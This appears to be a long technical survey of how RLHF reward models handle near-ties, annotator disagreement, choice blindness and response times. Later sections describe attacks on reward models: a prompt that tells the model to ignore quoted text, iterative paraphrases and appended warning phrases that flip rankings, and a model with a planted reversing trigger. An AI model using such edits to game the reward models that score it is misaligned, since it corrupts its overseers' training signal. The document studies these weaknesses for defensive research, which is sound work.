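On a clear pair, the margin reflects every difference between the responses. If the longer response leads by 1.2, it may be better, or the model may be rewarding its length. To tell which, an experimenter would have to decide how large a lead the better content deserves. On a human near-tie, the experimenter doesn't have to decide this, because the annotators' verdict of "about equal" already includes whatever they think the length is worth. If the reward model consistently scores the longer response higher, it gives length more weight than they do. The model in the earlier example adds 0.41 points for being the longer response. If other differences in wording spread the margin by 0.5, it would rank the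 longer response first in 79% of these near-ties, while people would choose it half the time.

The two responses should differ in only one cue. Otherwise they may be nearly tied because each has a different real strength, such as a clearer explanation in one and a more accurate explanation in the other. A reward model that weighs these qualities differently from the annotators may be wrong, but it isn't using a shortcut.

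Near-ties also make it easier to see whether the cue affects people. An experimenter can measure a shift in a reward model's margin on any pair, but people usually give only their choices. Under Case V, a cue worth 0.2σ moves the vote from 50% to 56% on a perfect tie, but only from 98.3% to 98.8% on a pair with a gap of 3σ.

Confirming that a natural pair is a near-tie takes hundreds of labels, so experimenters will usually prefer to create a near-tie by editing one response and pairing the result with the original. Annotators still have to check that the edit didn't change the response's quality.

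### A test design

The following design is also a proposal that combines standard methods. It uses length as the cue.

The experimenter starts with pairs that range from near-ties to easy choices and has several people label each pair on a form with a tie option. Some annotators see a few pairs twice.

Next, the experimenter adds the cue in graded doses, for example by lengthening a response by 10%, 25% and 50%. A single dose might move the margin because of one unlucky phrase, but that is a less likely explanation for a shift that grows over three doses. The cue should go on A in some versions and on B in others, because testing only one side could miss the problem. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that a judge that rewards the cue makes new mistakes only when the cue is on the worse response, while a judge that punishes it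 makes new mistakes only when it is on the better one.

The design also needs control edits, which change the wording about as much as the other edits but keep the length the same. They provide the formula's τ and show how much of any shift comes from rewording alone. Lukassen and colleagues use two kinds of control in their tests of typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. To test whether a note about someone's identity changes the verdict, they compare it with a neutral note that calls the person a software engineer. They also send the original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change with the cue. Repeating the input doesn't change a reward model's score, so the control edits have to serve as both controls.

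Language models tend to change more than they are asked to when they edit text, and Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed another way to control for this. In one test they put typos into 30% of the words of film reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to switch its first letter from a vowel to a consonant, or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute this rise to the first letter. Reber and colleagues instead compared the rewrite with a second one, in which GPT-4o changed the first letter back to a vowel but left the typos out. That version also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the letter was zero. When they applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect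 than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested.

The two rewrites cancel out unwanted changes only if those changes are the same in both directions and add a fixed amount to the score. Correcting typos meets these conditions. Changing length meets them less well, because lengthening a response usually adds material and shortening it removes some.

People then have to judge the edited pairs. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so the drop may not mean that a strong shortcut overturned clear preferences. People might also prefer a plain solution to a fearful or angry one, and only their judgments of the rewritten pairs could show whether they do.

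*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) includes such a check for language-model judges. For each of several kinds of edit, three computer science graduates compared 250 original answers with their edited versions on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equivalent. An equivalence test then checks whether the average rating lies within a narrow band around "no difference". This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which nearly always happens when the sample is small enough. The judges' scores fell by more than the annotators' ratings could explain.

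### Fitting people and the reward model together

The last step is to fit the human choices and the reward model's margins together. Let q be the difference in quality between A and B before the edits, as people see it, and let d be the dose on A minus the dose on B. A simple version has one equation for people and one for the reward model:

P(person chooses A) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−(q + h·d))),

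m = a·q + c·d + noise.

As before, λ is half the lapse rate. A dose of the cue is worth h to people and c to the reward model, and a converts people's units into the model's. We want to estimate c/a − h, the extra value the model gives to a dose. If a is 1.2, c is 0.6 and h is 0.1, a dose is worth 0.5 to the reward model in people's units and 0.1 to people. A fuller version would add a tie term, like Davidson's, and let λ and h vary between annotators.

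A joint fit treats q as uncertain, which avoids a bias that arises when q is first estimated from the votes and then compared with the margins. Each pair has only a few votes, so the estimates of q are very noisy, and noise in a predictor flattens the fitted slope, a. If half the variation in the estimates were noise, a would be half as large as it should be and c/a twice as large. The reward model would then appear to rely on a shortcut even if it valued the cue exactly as people do.

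Several published methods cover parts of such a fit. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for presentation order, response length and a judge's affinity for particular models. *BayesJudge* estimates each annotator's pattern of errors along with the verdict on each pair. It recovered these patterns accurately in simulated data with known answers.

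*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to separate noise from systematic leanings. In one simulated example, a standard measure of agreement between graders fell below zero because the human graders gave higher scores throughout. Agreement rose substantially after the team removed each grader's average leaning, which showed that most of the disagreement was bias, not noise. The framework also uses partial pooling, which draws the estimate for a grader with few judgments toward the average of similar graders.

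### How many judgments the test needs

An experimenter needs about 194 independent labels to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. The number rises quickly as the preference gets closer to even.

| Aim | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Tell 76% from 50% | 27 |
| Tell 60% from 50% | 194 |
| Tell 55% from 50% | 783 |
| Show that an even split lies between 40% and 60% | 214 |

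These figures are higher than the earlier ones, which were based on two standard errors, because they allow for unlucky samples. With the earlier figure of 15 judgments for a 76% preference, an experimenter would miss the preference about half the time.

Nobody is likely to collect 194 labels for one pair, so the experimenter has to pool labels across pairs. Pooled labels are a little less informative, because labels on the same pair tend to agree for reasons unrelated to the cue. If the true vote share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the experimenter needs about 230 labels at three per pair (77 pairs), or about 350 at ten per pair (36 pairs).

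Collecting a few labels on each of many pairs is therefore the cheapest way to estimate the average effect of a cue, but it is a poor way to classify any single pair. Two votes for A and one tie, for example, fit a near-tie, a mild preference and a divided public about equally well. The experimenter could collect three labels for most pairs and 20 or more for a smaller set.

Estimating a lapse rate also takes many labels. Five errors in 100 judgments of easy pairs are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%, and so with a lapse rate of about 3% to 23%.

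Testing the reward model takes far less work. With τ = 0.5, 20 cue edits and 20 control edits of a single pair give the difference in their average effects to within about 0.3, easily precise enough to detect a shift of 1.5. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 390 edits of each kind, which can come from many pairs.

### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run the whole design on reward models. Lukassen and colleagues excluded reward models because five of their nine kinds of bias test reorder the responses or refer to them by label, and neither applies to a model that scores each response separately.

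The closest study is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The team made 100 pairs of responses for each of five features, including length, list formatting and jargon, and used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting so that the two responses would differ mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair and could answer "tie". Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the same pairs.

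The reward models scored the longer response higher in 60.1% of cases, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models were nearly indifferent to jargon, and the gap came from people's dislike of it. In terms of the joint fit, c is near zero and h is negative. A test without human judgments would have missed this gap. It would also have wrongly flagged the reward models' strong preference for lists, which people liked about as much.

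The human labels were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, leaving out ties and fully split votes. Three annotators choosing between the two responses at random would average 75%. The score was 71.9% for length and 77.3% for jargon, so many of these pairs may have been close to ties. On a near-tie, the majority vote of three annotators is close to random, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. The study's finding that models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases therefore overstates their errors. The average leanings are more reliable. Random choices pull an average toward 50%, so people probably disliked the longer responses more than the 33.7% figure suggests.

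With 300 judgments per feature, the study was large enough to detect a 60% leaning among people. But it tested only one dose of each feature and compared preference rates without fitting people and reward models together. Adding more doses and a joint fit would not be very expensive. Using 80 pairs, with three doses plus the unedited version and three labels for each, takes 960 judgments. Comparing every original with its strongest edit adds 240, and 100 easy pairs bring the total to 1,300. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid most of their annotators a dollar per submission, so the labels would cost about $1,300.

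### What the test cannot settle

The test compares the reward model with people, so it cannot show whether people are right to value the cue. If annotators reward lists because lists look thorough, and the model has learned to do the same, c/a equals h and the test finds no excess. Deciding whether this is a shared mistake requires other evidence, such as whether readers understand more from lists. The experiment may also change what people value. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, list formatting was much more closely linked to human choices in the edited pairs than in ordinary training pairs. The team suggests that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable.

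Edits can change quality as well as style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats edits that change only one attribute of a text as unattainable and uses a language model to approximate them. The problem may grow with the dose. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of language-model judges, includes an edit that lengthens a response by repeating its sentences, which makes it strictly worse. People's preference for the response should then fall as the dose rises, and the joint fit would wrongly record their dislike of repetition as a negative h for length. Human judgments of the edited pairs can reveal a change in quality, but a few hundred labels cannot rule out a small one.

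The average shift can also be zero when a reward model relies on a shortcut. For example, a reward model might add a point for bullets in answers about cooking and subtract one for bullets in messages of condolence, while people don't care about bullets in either. The average shift is then zero, and the cue's effect shows up only as a larger spread, with flips in both directions at large margins. The experimenter can let c vary by type of prompt, but each type then needs enough pairs of its own. The normal distribution may also fit poorly if most edits don't change the score and a rare phrase moves it by several points.

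Finally, the causes can coincide. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) notes that longer responses are more tiring to judge and may raise annotators' error rate. It models the chance of a wrong label as depending on the responses' lengths, among other things. If tired annotators pick the longer response by default, their errors train the reward model to reward length. The test would detect a real shortcut but wouldn't show that it came from the labels. To show that, the developer would have to correct the labels, retrain the model and measure c again.

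## What human labels show about indifference, disagreement and error

When annotators disagree about a pair, developers usually keep the majority's choice and treat the dissent as error. Zhang and colleagues examined this assumption using two datasets in which several people judged every pair.

### Disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. Each annotator marks one response as slightly or significantly better, or calls the pair a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who score every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, counting a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant.

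"Diverging Preferences" counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one reported a significant preference. This included 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators reported significant preferences for opposing responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find the causes, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

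| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

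One unclear request was for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement among annotators comes from individual taste, not mistakes.

The study gives good evidence that differences in taste cause disagreement, but weaker evidence against annotators' mistakes as a cause. The "errors" in the table are errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive. The table has no category for annotators' own mistakes, which nobody could recognise by reading the two responses. Two responses also nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher trying to explain a disagreement will usually find a reason. The study did not classify pairs on which annotators agreed, so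 it does not show how often the same differences cause no disagreement.

Labeling mistakes can create a lot of apparent disagreement. If four annotators all prefer the same response but each picks the wrong one 5% of the time, their labels will conflict on 19% of pairs.

Other studies found that annotators rarely give opposite verdicts. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which tests a system for generating research ideas, two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on 10%. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other did not. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs. The two groups agreed on 70% and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

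These low rates are compatible with the 39% in MultiPref, because four annotators have more chances to conflict than two. If each annotator independently picked response A 22% of the time, picked B equally often, and otherwise reported a tie, any two would contradict each other on 10% of pairs, but a group of four would include at least one contradiction on 36%. Many of those conflicts would be between slight preferences, which Zhang and colleagues left out, but a near-tie still counts as diverging if just one annotator overstates a preference.

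### How reward models score ties and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or every annotator's label. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on MultiPref. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

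| Reward model and test data | Annotators agree on a winner | Most annotators report a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| All labels, MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Skywork, MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Majority labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These averages cannot fall below 0.5, because they always refer to the response the model prefers. Even so, 0.66 is high for pairs that most annotators called ties. An average of 0.66 corresponds to a margin of about 0.66, half the 1.32 margin for an average of 0.79. The model never saw these pairs in training, so it cannot have memorised arbitrary labels for them and must have applied weights learned from other pairs. Those weights may include shortcuts, but we cannot tell from the averages which features were responsible.

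Training on every label made the models less confident on both clear pairs and ties. On MultiPref, the corresponding margins fell to 0.32 for ties and 0.71 for agreed pairs, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

The models did not treat diverging pairs as ties either. A model trained on HelpSteer2 to predict the majority's scores scored the two responses 0.86 points apart on ties, 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging pairs. Where annotators had significant preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34. On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge named a winner on 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed pairs, but on only 43% of ties.

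### Predicting disagreement as well as quality

A small margin is therefore a poor sign that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested it using the area under the ROC curve, which here is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random pair with strong preferences on both sides as more divisive than a random pair without them. Guessing would score 0.5, and ranking pairs by small margin scored slightly less.

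Their alternative gives each response a mean and a variance, as in Thurstone's model. Training also uses the strength labels. If the scores drawn for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the pair counts as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

These fixed cut-offs let the model separate indifference from disagreement, which a plain vote cannot do. Suppose the average difference is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of annotators should report a tie and almost none a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 3, only 13% should report a tie and 62% should report a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses.

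The model also allows the two draws to be correlated during training, with a higher correlation when more annotators report a tie. The table compares this method with an earlier one that treats the draws as independent and ignores ties and strength. It also includes a classifier that predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5.

| Method | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
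|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new methods improved detection by up to about 0.16, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a model that scores 0.615 still ranks the two pairs wrongly almost four times in ten. It could help a developer choose which pairs to send for more labels, but it is too unreliable to replace those labels.

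### Why an even vote is ambiguous

When a form has no tie option, repeated questions can supply some of the missing information. Suppose that an annotator chooses A with probability p and answers independently each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)².

An indifferent annotator chooses A with probability p = 0.5 and repeats their choice half the time. If half the annotators choose A 95% of the time and the other half choose B 95% of the time, the overall vote is still even, but each annotator repeats their choice 90.5% of the time.

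| Annotators | Vote for A | Same person, asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two equal camps with 95% preferences | 50% | 90.5% | 50% |
| All prefer A, with 5% slips | 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| All mildly prefer A | 70% | 58% | 58% |

The last two columns differ only when annotators differ from one another. If p varies between annotators, then

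self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × the variance of p.

For the two camps, the variance is 0.2025 and the gap is 40.5 percentage points. A dozen repeated judgments would usually be enough to tell self-agreement of 90.5% from 50%. These judgments could come from several people and pairs, as long as the pairs are of the same kind.

The calculation assumes that annotators don't remember their earlier answers. If they do, they may repeat a choice they first made at random. An indifferent annotator who breaks every tie in favour of the longer response will also be perfectly consistent. Waiting several days before asking again reduces the effect of memory, and reversing the order of the responses exposes a habit of choosing the one on the left, but neither exposes a habit of choosing the longer one.

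### How often annotators agree with themselves

Few preference datasets include repeated questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbot responses that draw on personal information, repeated some in a small test. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

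If all participants were equally consistent, a 68% repeat rate would correspond to choosing the favoured response 80% of the time. A judge at the discrimination threshold, who chooses the better response 75% of the time, would repeat the choice 62.5% of the time. The participants' preferences were therefore only a little stronger than that on average, even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Some of the other 32% may not be reversals, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat.

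Judgments can be much steadier when the question isn't about preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Different annotators' ratings of overall similarity correlated at only 0.47, so people can be consistent with themselves without agreeing with one another.

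Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where people score individual responses. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

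The team examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later seemed evasive. Four cases looked like careless reading or confusion about the task.

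These proportions apply only to large inconsistencies, not to preference labels in general. The researchers also inferred what the annotators were thinking from the text and the scores. Moreover, an annotator who scores more generously on Tuesday than on Monday may still prefer the same response on both days.

Inconsistent annotators' ratings may also be skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. Some of the difference may come from the limits of the scale, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

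High self-agreement doesn't prove that annotators who disagree have different tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, but they wouldn't change someone's preference for short answers over long ones.

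### When annotators defend a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how stable preferences are, using a method called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most did not notice the swap, and many explained why they had chosen that face.

Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset published by Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants had to explain their decision on a new page showing only the selected response. On four of each participant's pages, Wu instead showed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, leaving 91% undetected.

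Wu used language models to classify the explanations, then checked the results by hand. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reasons fitted the response the participant had chosen. In 21%, they fitted the rejected response shown on the screen. In 35.5%, they were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

Weak preferences could explain these results, since someone who barely cared which response won would have little reason to object to a swap. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If everyone preferred the same responses equally strongly, that rate would mean each person chose the preferred response about 67% of the time. But two groups with firm, opposite preferences would also produce low agreement. Wu did not ask participants to make the same choice twice, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

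Poor memory could also be responsible, since participants had to compare the text on the page with one they could no longer see. But in about a third of the swapped trials, they gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they evidently remembered something about that choice. They may have written their reasons without reading the new page closely.

Others probably noticed the swap but said nothing at the time, as nine participants who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have trusted the website over their own memory, or thought that complaining wasn't worth the effort. Even the 21% who praised the rejected response may not have changed their minds, because a response can have merits and still be the worse of the two.

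Showing people both responses again and asking for a new choice would help separate these explanations. People with weak preferences should often choose differently, while people who had forgotten the text or trusted the website should usually return to their original choice. The experiment would also need repeated trials without a swap, because earlier studies that Wu cites found that a swap can change people's later choices.

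The 91% suggests that annotators would be poor at catching labels that software had reversed. It is not an error rate for preference labels, since the swap came after the choice. Wu mentions one such software error, a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Asking how strong a preference is

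Repeating questions costs money, so developers often ask annotators to rate the strength of their preference instead. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The ratings may be informative, but a "much better" rating doesn't guarantee that the annotator will give the same answer next time.

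Annotators also use rating scales differently, so one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better" even when they prefer the same response. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* proposes showing annotators two pairs and asking which preference is stronger. If someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the reward model should give the first pair the larger margin. The pairs can come from different prompts, so these labels could connect reward units across prompts, which ordinary comparisons leave separate.

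The method worked with artificial labels. A language model trained on strength comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's scores beat a standard DPO model 62.4% of the time, according to a separate reward model. Training on the score differences themselves gave 61.3%. With comparisons from GPT-4.1-mini on a smaller dataset, the figures were 62.2% and 56.9%. None of these tests used human strength comparisons. A person would have to read two prompts and four responses for each label, and may find it hard to say whether a better recipe matters more than a better poem.

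### Response times

The time annotators take to choose can also indicate how close two options are for them, without anyone having to ask. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, studied choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money. People took longest when their other choices implied that they were close to indifferent. They were also more likely to reverse a slow choice than a fast one when they saw the same problem again.

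*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows why response times are useful even when one option wins most of the votes. Suppose that response A is worth 1 more than B to 60% of annotators, while B is worth 2 more than A to the other 40%. A wins the vote, but B is worth 0.2 more on average. Votes alone can't reveal this because they don't measure how strongly each annotator prefers one response. But if stronger preferences produce faster choices, the annotators who choose B will be noticeably quicker.

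The paper gives a condition that rules out such cases. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, with p above one half. Let F_A(t) be the share of those choices that people make within time t, and F_B(t) the same for choices of B. If

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_A(t) at every t,

then A is worth at least as much as B on average. With a 60% vote for A, the share of B choices made by any given time may be at most 1.5 times the share of A choices. The result holds for any distribution of values, but it does assume that a larger difference in value always leads to a faster choice.

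When a vote is evenly split, response times could help distinguish indifference from disagreement, since indifferent people should answer slowly and people with firm, opposing preferences should answer quickly. A standard model of decision times can be used to roughly estimate the size of this effect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version in which evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches a limit for one response or the other. The difference in value between the two responses sets the average speed at which evidence accumulates. If response times are ignored, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

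In this model, people with a 95% preference take 61% as long to respond, on average, as people who are indifferent. Individual times vary widely, so detecting this difference reliably would take about 45 timed judgments of each kind. People with a 73% preference take 92% as long, and distinguishing them from indifferent people would take more than a thousand judgments of each kind. Response times are therefore better for detecting groups with strong preferences than for confirming that people are exactly indifferent.

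These calculations cover only the decision. Annotators also have to read the responses, and long or technical ones take longer to read however strong the preference is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by comparing response times only within the same annotator and among pairs of similar length. They then trained the reward model to give larger margins to preferences that seemed stronger.

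With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match a Bradley–Terry model. With real times from MultiPref, it performed poorly. That may be weak evidence about response times in general, because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, and the recorded times include this extra work.

The team tested two other measures of preference strength on MultiPref. Using annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched Bradley–Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. But this measure needs several labels for every pair, and it gives a divided pair a low strength whether the annotators barely care or have strong, opposing preferences.

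## Experiments that reword or restyle the responses

Human labels show how close people find the two responses in a pair. To find out what changes a reward model's scores, researchers edit the responses and score them again. By the earlier flip-probability formula, an edit with no average effect flips a pair less than half the time, however small the margin. If a single edit flips more than half of the pairs, it must be shifting the margins in one direction. A lower flip rate is ambiguous unless we also know the starting margins and how people judge the edited pairs.

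### The same edit on both responses

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs from RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding "and true is true" five times at the end. Others imitate everyday noise, with paraphrases, typos, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A third group is specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a Python program. Most of the edits change both responses in the same way, so the ranking should stay the same even if the text reads worse.

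The team tested seven reward models that output scores, three language models that name the better response, and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell for models of every size and type, often to below 50% on the more adversarial edits. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

One edit exploits a flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs, where the correct solution always has its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution always has its answer under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. People would not be indifferent between a right solution and a wrong one, so these pairs are not near-ties in human preference, and the models must have relied partly on the format. The models' own margins could still have been small, and the study does not sort its results by starting margin.

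Another edit produced more flips than random changes could. It quotes the chosen response in the prompt, tells the model to ignore the quotation, and then gives the real instruction. The accuracy of a reward model that the team had trained in the ordinary way fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, so at least 67% of its correct rankings must have flipped. The model may penalise a response for repeating the quoted text. It is less clear whether that counts as a shortcut, because nobody asked people to judge these odd prompts.

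Accuracy can drop because the text is hard to read, rather than because of a shortcut or near-indifference. Heavy typos, or a prompt in a letter-substitution cipher, can shrink the margin because the model has lost information.

Wu and colleagues also tried to make reward models steadier. They trained a model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, using the loss

(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²,

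where R is the model's score, s is the score in the training data, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α is usually 10. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term. "Edited" covers all the edits that apply to a category.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original | Standard, edited | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
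| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases roughly halved the loss of accuracy in the two chat categories, although most of the edits don't resemble paraphrases. Part of this improvement arose because the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate before the edits and so had less accuracy to lose. On safety, it was less accurate than the standard model on both the original and edited pairs. It was still more useful in practice. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, language-model judges favoured the paraphrase-trained model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons.

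Paraphrasing also serves as a rough control. Outside the safety category, it lowered the standard model's accuracy by only 5 to 7 points, while the other edits lowered it by 16 to 22. If most margins were so small that any rewording could reverse them, paraphrasing should have lowered accuracy more. The comparison is imperfect because a paraphrase may change scores less than a row of quotation marks does. The team checked small samples of the edits by hand but did not ask people which edited response they preferred.

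### Rewriting until the ranking flips

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for edits that flip the ranking instead of using a fixed list. It starts from pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the label. For each response, it finds the five word positions that affect the score most and has GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning. It repeats this up to 15 times and stops as soon as the ranking flips.

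A separate procedure appends a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the preferred response and an endorsement to the other. It tries up to five pairs of phrases. The study also includes a reward model with a planted trigger that reverses its rankings. This fault is unrelated to near-ties.

The table gives the results for the other three models on HH-RLHF and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers.

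| Reward model and data | Initially correct | Of these, flipped by paraphrase | Of these, flipped by appended phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B, HH-RLHF | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B, HH-RLHF | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B, HH-RLHF | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B, TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
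| Beaver 7B, TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

Flips were generally more common where initial accuracy was lower, as expected if many of the correct rankings were close calls. A model could reach 62% by recognising the better response in 24% of pairs and guessing on the rest, in which case about three in five of its correct rankings would be lucky guesses. People don't match HH-RLHF's labels well either, as the choice-blindness experiment showed. The TruthfulQA labels are even weaker because they come from an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers.

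The study's definition of instability does not exclude near-ties. It requires people's preference to survive the edit, but that preference can be of any size, so a pair that splits people 51 to 49 counts as much as one on which everyone agrees. The study did not check with human judges that the preference survived. On a near-tie, a small change of wording might reverse people's preference as well as the reward model's. It is more doubtful that the preference survives an appended warning, because a reader who only slightly preferred an answer might reasonably switch on seeing that it may be harmful.

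As with any search, flip rates above one half don't prove a one-way push here.

### Recovery after paraphrases and after appended phrases

The study then tries to undo the flips with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. One repair method learns from these features how much to raise or lower each score. Another suppresses the 200 features that the edits activate most.

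On HH-RLHF, the learned correction restored 81–100% of the rankings that appended phrases had flipped, depending on the model. It restored only 21–65% of those flipped by paraphrasing. For Skywork Llama, it still restored 69% when tested on warnings and endorsements it had not been trained on.

The appended phrases therefore seem to affect the score through a common cue. If warnings lower the score and endorsements raise it, one correction can offset all of these effects. Random flips of close pairs would not produce such a regular pattern to correct.

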